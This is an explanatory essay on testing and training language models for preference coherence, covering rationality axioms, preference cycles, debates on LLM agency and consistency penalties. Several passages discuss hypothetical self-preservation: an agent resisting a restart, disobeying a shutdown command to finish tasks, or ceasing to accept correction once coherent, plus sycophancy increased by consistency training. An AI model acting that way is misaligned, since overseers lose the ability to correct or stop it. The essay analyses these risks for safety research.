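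Other misinterpretations can produce a cycle. Suppose an agent with the same ranking considers tea and water when offered tea or coffee, considers both when offered coffee or water, but considers only water when offered tea or water. It picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. By monotonicity, this agent must also take water when offered tea alone. If it takes tea instead, misinterpretation of this kind cannot explain the cycle. More generally, an agent that chooses correctly from every single-option menu must consider everything on longer menus, so any contradiction in its choices must come from its ranking.

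The model is testable only because it assumes monotonicity. Without that assumption, an observer could suppose that the agent considers only the option it ends up choosing. Kops and Tsakas show that any choices from the menus on offer would then fit the model and reveal nothing about the agent's ranking. Saying that the agent misunderstood the question is therefore a weak defence of inconsistent choices unless there is separate evidence of how the agent understood it.

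The condition also rules out some sensible changes of choice. Someone might accept an invitation to tea but decline if the host also offers cocaine, because that offer changes what accepting tea would involve. A tester can check for this by stating in the prompt what the added option might reveal. If the prompt already gives the user's budget, adding a cheap laptop to the menu provides little new information, so a reversal is harder to excuse.

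It is not always clear whether a change of wording leaves the choice the same. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in allocation games, but moved towards maximizing their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context. A fair-minded agent might make the same shift, because dividing money with another person is a different problem from picking numbers in a table, but the shift could also be arbitrary sensitivity to wording.

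### Gaps, short cuts and conflicting texts

A violation does not always show which axiom failed. The Allais choices normally count as a violation of independence, but Helzner points to the philosopher Isaac Levi's analysis, in which the chooser cannot compare some of the options. Such a chooser may pick either option without violating independence, but violates completeness.

The usual test for a gap is to improve one option slightly, but this works only if the agent reliably recognizes the improvement. Even then, noise that affects both versions of the option equally can look like a gap, so it also helps to let the agent say that it cannot compare the options.

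Shortcuts in planning can also look like strange preferences. Suppose a player can take 3 points now, or take 1 point now and 5 in the next round. A player who looks only one step ahead takes the 3 points and appears to prefer 3 points to 6, so Abels and colleagues estimate short-sighted planning along with preferences. A simpler check is to offer the player a direct choice between 3 points and 6. If the player takes 6, its planning was at fault. Similarly, an agent that uses a greedy rule for 100 linked decisions may choose consistently when it faces them two at a time.

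Conflict in the training data is hard to test for without retraining, but violations that cluster around particular items are a clue to it. In the city comparisons by Chawla and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers violated strong stochastic transitivity in 13.8% of the sets of three cities that included Denver, compared with an average of 5.7%. General noise would not concentrate violations on one city. The researchers distinguish such confusion about particular items from disagreement about values, where each ranking may be a sensible moral view.

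Training can also cause inconsistency without any conflict between texts. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to train a language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that strong reward models also have position bias and warns that training could pass this bias on to the language models.

### Irrational reasoning and misaligned values

A model can act badly because it has the wrong values or because it pursues the right ones poorly. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, propose measuring the second failure separately. Their "rational value risk" is

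E[U(rational answer)] − E[U(model's answer)],

where U is the utility that a given set of values assigns to an answer and E is the average over questions and answers. A risk of zero means that the model does as well by those values as a rational reasoner would.

Qian and He give a correct answer to a mathematics problem a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and assume that a rational reasoner is always correct, so the risk is the error rate. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 0.042 on GSM8K (school-level problems) and 0.885 on MathArena (recent competition problems). GPT-5.5 scored 0.431 on MathArena. Qian and He conclude that reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder, but a student who cannot solve an olympiad problem is not irrational. Their formal definition compares a model with the best version of the same network, whereas these figures compare it with a reasoner that is always correct.

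The results for open-ended conversation come closer to separating irrationality from misalignment. The researchers used answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of rational ones. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had a risk of 0.402 when another DeepSeek model judged the answers, but 0.122 when Llama judged them itself. The larger figure may include misalignment between Llama's values and the judge's, which the measure is supposed to leave out. The smaller figure is closer to a measure of failure by Llama's own standards, although models may also be biased towards their own answers.

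*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into squared bias, the part caused by systematic mistakes, and variance, the part caused by answers that differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Asking the question repeatedly would reveal the second model's error but not the first's, and an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal would likewise pass every consistency test.

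Voting, or taking the most common of several answers, gives a rough estimate of how much of a model's error varies from one answer to the next. When Qian and He used it with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the risk fell from 0.451 with two answers to 0.212 with 32. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time, so much of the original error must have come from variation.

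A model's decisions can also differ because its beliefs differ, which makes inconsistent preferences harder to identify. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then look for the weights on each kind of error that best explain those decisions. For example, suppose a model recommends treating a patient whose chance of having a disease it puts at 10%. This makes sense only if missing the disease is at least nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If the model then advises against treating a similar patient whose chance it puts at 30%, missing the disease can be at most about 2.3 times as bad. No single set of weights fits both decisions. Without the stated probabilities, an observer could have attributed the difference to the model's beliefs about the two patients.

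### Whether incoherence counts against agency

Philosophers disagree about whether such contradictions show that language models are not agents. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models will be incoherent however large they become, because their procedure for choosing words differs in structure from rational choice. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value, while a language model picks words according to how probable they are as a continuation of the text.

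Goldstein's example about probabilities uses two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. The model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their chances is correct.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
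| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it assigns a 30% chance to A, 40% to B, and only 30% to "A or B". Betting at those odds, it will pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A happens and $40 for one that pays $100 if B happens, then sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty could instead give the weighted average of the possible answers to each question, and those averages add up correctly.

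Preferences can fail in the same way. If the model gives the ranking ABC a probability of 0.4 and BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each, its most probable answers form a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Goldstein notes that many philosophical theories require some basic coherence before a system counts as having beliefs and desires, and doubts that language models can meet this requirement.

The argument depends on the model being uncertain what to answer. If one ranking has a probability above one half, the most probable answer to every question follows that ranking, so there is no cycle. Goldstein accepts that very confident models could avoid cycles, but expects training to prevent such confidence, because a good predictor of text spreads its probability over many continuations. That is reasonable for a model that only predicts text. But the word "never" in the title is too strong, because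 reinforcement learning can reward a model for concentrating its probability on the best action, and a model that calculates before it answers may be almost certain of its final choice.

One reply is that people also have intransitive preferences, and nobody concludes that they lack desires. Goldstein agrees that an agent can be somewhat incoherent, but argues that psychologists explain human mistakes as noise or specific biases that interfere with the pursuit of goals, whereas token probabilities fully explain what a language model writes. However, token probabilities and preferences could both explain what a model writes, just as nerve signals and the desire for a drink can both explain why a person reaches for a glass. If something like a preference determines the token probabilities, as the steering experiment on Gemma suggests, the preference affects the text through those probabilities.

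Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They warn against a "Performance-Existence Fallacy", which is to infer from a system's poor performance that it lacks the capacity altogether. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue instead that people should not treat agents built on language models as normal agents, partly because these agents are so unpredictable. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, takes a middle position, that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at one purpose. Shea's view fits the evidence best, since models are far more consistent about some choices than about others.

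### Which entity is inconsistent

Goldstein also considers a different reply, that the contradictory answers come from different agents. A model that has its earlier answers in context can make later ones fit them, so there may be an "agent of the context" that lasts for one conversation even if the underlying model is not an agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a conversation.

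Others give personas a larger role. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) identifies three strong candidates for what has a language model's mental states: the process that runs through one conversation, a persona within that process, and a persona the model can produce in many conversations. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the idea that such characters can have minds against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards them as projections by the user. Anthropic treats its assistant persona as central to how its models behave but says it is an open question whether there is any agency outside that persona.

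Which answers a tester may compare depends on what counts as one agent. If each conversation is a separate agent, a contradiction between two conversations is like a disagreement between two people. But a tester who can always choose a smaller unit can explain away any contradiction, because a single answer cannot contradict itself. The tester should therefore choose the unit in advance, on grounds such as shared memory or a stable persona. A company that uses one model in thousands of conversations has to deal with contradictions between them, whether or not the conversations belong to one agent.

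### Consequences for prediction and safety

The explanations support different conclusions, even when the observed cycle is the same.

| Explanation | Agency | Predictability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The agent may have one set of goals. | Clear choices are predictable, but close ones are not. | Those goals can still be harmful. |
| Position or wording | The affected choices say little about goals. | Predictions require knowing the exact prompt. | Whoever controls the presentation can steer the agent. |
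| Reinterpretation | The agent's goals may be fully consistent. | Predictions require knowing how it understands the options. | Good goals can lead to the wrong action. |
| Several rankings or personas | The agent may be a persona or a conversation. | An average can misdescribe every conversation. | A rare persona needs its own tests. |
| Preferential gap | An agent need not rank everything. | Only choices outside the gap are predictable. | The gap need not make the agent exploitable. |
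| Heuristic | The agent may have goals but limited means. | Small tests may not predict large tasks. | Tests should match the size of real tasks. |
| Conflict in the training data | This depends on what the conflict produced. | Disputed subjects are the least predictable. | Those subjects need the most testing. |
| No preferences | There is no agency in this kind of choice. | Habits may predict behaviour, but goals will not. | Accidents are a greater concern than hidden goals. |

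Predictability matters for safety because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. Ajayi and colleagues point out that coherent, stable values would let people anticipate what a model does in new situations. If a model switches between rankings, its average preferences are a poor guide to what it will do, since each user receives only one answer. In the example with three rankings, a user who asks about A and B has a one-in-three chance of getting the less common answer.

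Goldstein sees a possible benefit in incoherence. If powerful language models turned against humanity, people might use money pumps to take their resources. Since a model can become coherent over a long conversation, Goldstein also suggests that shorter conversations may be safer. But an agent that exists only within one conversation might resist a restart, because the agent that replaces it could have different preferences.

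Trading with a hostile system to exploit its inconsistent preferences would be an unreliable defence. A system that keeps a record of its trades can refuse to complete a losing series, and a hostile system need not accept its opponents' offers. Most importantly, an agent can be inconsistent about small matters but consistent about a dangerous one. A model that prefers stealing by fraud to stealing by hacking, hacking to bribery, and bribery to fraud has cyclic preferences, but it may still prefer all three to staying honest.

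## Training models to be more consistent

Developers can try to remove a model's contradictions as well as measure them. Most training scores one answer at a time, so it gives no signal when two answers conflict. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. Each answer may look reasonable until it is compared with the others. The paper proposes scoring groups of related answers together.

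### Turning axioms into penalties

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews derives such scores from the axioms. A developer computes a penalty from the model's answers to invented choice problems. The penalty is zero when a single objective could explain all the answers. As in testing, the developer doesn't need an answer key. Andrews describes separate penalties for probabilities, purchases and choices under uncertainty.

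For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure loss per dollar of total stakes. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 40% and the chance of a dry day at 70%. A trader could sell it one ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains and another that pays 50 cents if it stays dry. At its stated odds, the model would pay 20 cents for the first and 35 cents for the second, then collect 50 cents whatever the weather. It would lose 5 cents on total stakes of $1, so the penalty is 0.05. This is also the size of the smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent, since lowering both by 5 percentage points makes them add up to 100%.

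For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's cost efficiency index, so an index of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.2. For choices under uncertainty, the penalty is the fraction by which the larger quantity in each comparison has to shrink before the contradiction disappears. This penalty detects contradictions that GARP misses. For example, the agent that bought twice as many of whichever ticket, rain or dry, cost twice as much gets a penalty of 0.5, because the larger quantity has to shrink by half.

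To use a penalty in training, a developer can minimize

ordinary training loss + λ × penalty,

where a larger λ gives consistency more weight against the quality of individual answers. The penalties mostly change gradually with the model's answers, which suits a process that works by small improvements. Pres and colleagues also describe a stricter method that considers only versions of the network that satisfy the consistency condition exactly.

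*Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and reports no training experiments. Andrews warns that a model with no penalty has well-defined beliefs and utilities, but that these "could be arbitrary". For example, a model could score zero on all three penalties by treating every outcome as equally likely and splitting every budget equally. Developers would still need other training signals, such as rewards for accurate and helpful answers.

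### What training has changed so far

Liu and colleagues improved consistency by changing the training data instead of adding a penalty. They started with people's judgments of which of two summaries was better, and reversed a random 10% to simulate mistakes. Their method, REPAIR, ranks the summaries of each text by how often they won and lost. It then generates comparisons that all agree with the ranking, including some for pairs that nobody had judged. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data.

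| Training data | Agreement with people | No cycle among five summaries | Same answer in both orders | Compatible answer to the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Judgments with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired comparisons and negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

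Training on the noisy judgments alone produced about three-quarters of the gain in transitivity. The repaired data also contained twice as many comparisons, which may explain some of the remaining gain. The model improved on negated questions only when its training included them, which suggests that training for one kind of consistency does not automatically improve another.

Training for accuracy can also reduce contradictions. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities less exploitable, although the training did not target consistency.

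Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used consistent choices for a different purpose, to predict what people will buy. They further trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on the purchases of simulated shoppers. A program generated 50,000 shoppers, most for training and the rest for validation. For each purchase, it drew random baskets that spent the whole budget until it found one that kept the shopper's record consistent with GARP.

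The researchers tested the model on 154 people who had each made 50 choices among three goods. Given 35 of a person's choices, the fine-tuned model predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original model, and the next 5, 10 or 15 with 17% to 18% less. Over ten choices, its predictions were better than the original model's for 121 people and worse for 33. Fine-tuning on consistent simulated shoppers improved the predictions even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP.

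But the experiment does not show that GARP caused the improvement. The simulated shoppers had the same budget as the real people and always spent all of it, so the model could have improved just by learning these facts. A control model trained on shoppers who spent the same budgets at random would have separated the two explanations. Predicting other people's choices is also a different task from choosing consistently, and Aguiar and Kashaev did not report whether the model's forecasts satisfied GARP.

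They see their method as complementary to Andrews's penalties, but point out that adding a penalty may disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose λ, and that the cost efficiency index is sensitive to how the tester designs the budgets.

### Showing a model its own cycles

A model might also revise its preferences when someone points out a contradiction. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked each model which of two cards it would rather have at a given point in a game of Dominion, a deck-building card game. They repeated this for 50 random sets of six cards and looked for cycles in the answers. They then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle.

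GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove its cycles every time, whether the question asked about keeping or removing them. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep its cycles.

A model that agrees to remove a cycle may still make the same choices, and the researchers did not report whether the models' later choices changed. Cards also matter only as a means of winning, so a cycle in preferences between them may just be a mistake about which card is stronger. A model might be less willing to revise its preferences about lives or honesty. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

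Lucassen and colleagues asked whether an AI system would keep its goals if it could change them. A system might accept human correction only because it has never noticed that this conflicts with its other goals. If it resolves the conflict by no longer accepting correction, becoming more coherent will make it less safe. They also consider a more hopeful interpretation, in which capable models are moving toward preferences that are both stable and compatible with correction. Evidence from two models and a card game is too limited to show which interpretation is right.

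### Coherence as a basis for trust

Coherence makes a model more predictable and its goals easier to inspect. If a model's choices fit a utility function, researchers can work out which functions fit and check whether any look dangerous. This is much harder with a model whose answers come from several rankings. Such checks matter because, as Chawla and colleagues note, people already use models to help with peer review and answer ethical questions.

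Consistency also matters when a program relies on a model's comparisons. A sorting program, for example, skips many comparisons by assuming transitivity. Liu and colleagues used several models to sort summaries and compared the results with human rankings. Phi-3-mini did about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo (correlations of 0.339 and 0.335), although its individual judgments were slightly less accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater transitivity. But Mistral 7B had fewer cycles than either and still produced a worse ranking (0.277), because its individual judgments agreed least with people's.

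A model can also become more consistent by making the same mistake every time. One that flatters users in every version of a question is more consistent than one that flatters them in only half. Pres and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can increase flattery in models built for their experiments.

The best reply is that a consistent fault is easier to find. A tester needs only one question to catch a model that always flatters, but may miss a model that flatters 1% of the time. This is a good reason to reduce arbitrary variation, if someone then tests the model and corrects the faults they find. It is a weaker reason to impose every axiom, because a model that reliably asks for instructions when it cannot rank two options is also predictable.

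### Coherence within a task

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, because it may hold values that it cannot measure on a single scale and so have incomplete preferences. The paper also argues that maximizing expected utility is not sufficient for rationality, because the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. It adds, as Thornley also argues, that agents can avoid exploitation without full coherence.

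Tan and colleagues suggest building AI tools with "locally coherent" preferences instead. A travel agent program, for example, could rank flights consistently by price and duration without having any preference about who wins an election. They would judge such a system by standards suited to its role rather than by how well it maximizes someone's preferences.

This design is attractive for narrow tools, but even a narrow task can bring values into conflict. The travel program may find a cheaper flight with an airline that sells its customers' data. If the program has no ranking of money against privacy, its choice will depend on something else, which the experiments on position bias suggest could be the order of the options. A defender of completeness can therefore argue that a deliberate trade-off is better than an accidental one. That argument is weaker if the program asks the user whenever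 it lacks a ranking, instead of choosing.

### When an agent should ask a human

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that incomplete preferences help keep an agent under human supervision. They analyse a game in which an agent can act, do nothing, or ask a human, who allows the action or stops it. The agent's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it must learn from the human's choices.

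Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to ask. Suppose a customer-service agent thinks that issuing a refund is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its manager, compared with doing nothing. Issuing the refund and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If the manager knows which value is right, asking is worth 5 on average, because she will allow the refund only when it is worth 10. Even if she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, asking is worth 4.

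But if the agent is certain that the refund is worth 10, asking the same manager is worth only 9, so it acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that asking a human who makes such mistakes is never the best choice for an agent without uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games, an agent that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utilities never asked.

The argument for incomplete preferences is that forced choices can make a sensible human look unreliable. Suppose the manager cares about customers' goodwill and the company's money but has no fixed way to trade one for the other. Giving a refund scores 3 for goodwill and 0 for money, while refusing scores 0 for goodwill and 2 for money. When she has to choose, she gives goodwill a random weight between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and gives money the rest. She picks the refund whenever the weight on goodwill is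 above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time.

An agent that assumes she has one fixed utility function will treat some of these choices as mistakes. At her average weights of one half each, the refund is worth 1.5 and refusing is worth 1. Asking then seems to be worth

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3,

so the agent issues the refund without asking. If it instead keeps goodwill and money separate, neither issuing the refund nor refusing it is better than asking on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend letting the people who provide training data say that they cannot compare two answers.

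The recommendation is sensible, but the argument does not show that only incomplete preferences can keep an agent under supervision. The agent in the example may ask, but it may also issue the refund, because neither option is better on both counts. It needs a further rule, such as always asking when it cannot rank its options. Incomplete preferences also do not help if the human does make mistakes and the agent has no uncertainty.

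An agent with complete preferences could also learn to ask the manager. If it treats her changing weights as what she really wants on each occasion, asking is worth 1.9 on average, compared with 1.5 for issuing the refund. The failure therefore comes from mistaking a change of mind for an error, and modelling gaps in preferences is one way to avoid that mistake.

### Which axioms to impose

Developers can impose some of the axioms without the others. Within a single task, penalizing cyclic preferences and answers that depend on the order of the options is easy to justify, but requiring completeness is harder to justify when the user has no ranking for the agent to follow. A developer who wants an agent to be cautious about unknown risks can choose a weaker standard than subjective expected utility. Andrews points to tests for agents that judge each option by the worst of several plausible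 sets of probabilities.

Continuity is a problem when one instruction should override everything else. Suppose an agent values obeying a shutdown command at 100 and each completed task at 30. It will disobey the command if doing so lets it finish at least four tasks. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the command absolute priority, which violates continuity but ensures that no number of tasks can outweigh the command.

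The standard objection is that absolute priorities can paralyse an agent. A strict rule against killing would forbid driving because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such rules are hard to apply but argue that a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most of the difficulty. An agent might still neglect its tasks to make a failed shutdown slightly less likely. Giving obedience to the command a large but finite value would avoid this, as long as developers limit how much the agent could gain by disobeying.

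Even transitivity can be a poor rule for training data. Reward models usually give each answer a single score, and single scores cannot represent cyclic judgments. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that can represent them by giving each answer several numbers. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) notes that cycles often arise when a judge combines several objectives into one verdict, and offers a training method that works with cyclic judgments. Forcing these judgments into one ranking, as REPAIR does, removes random mistakes but may also remove real disagreement.

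A model trained on cyclic judgments does not necessarily choose in cycles, because it can learn a stable compromise between the objectives. It is not yet known whether such models do this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no study has yet run GARP tests on models trained with methods that relax the single-score assumption.
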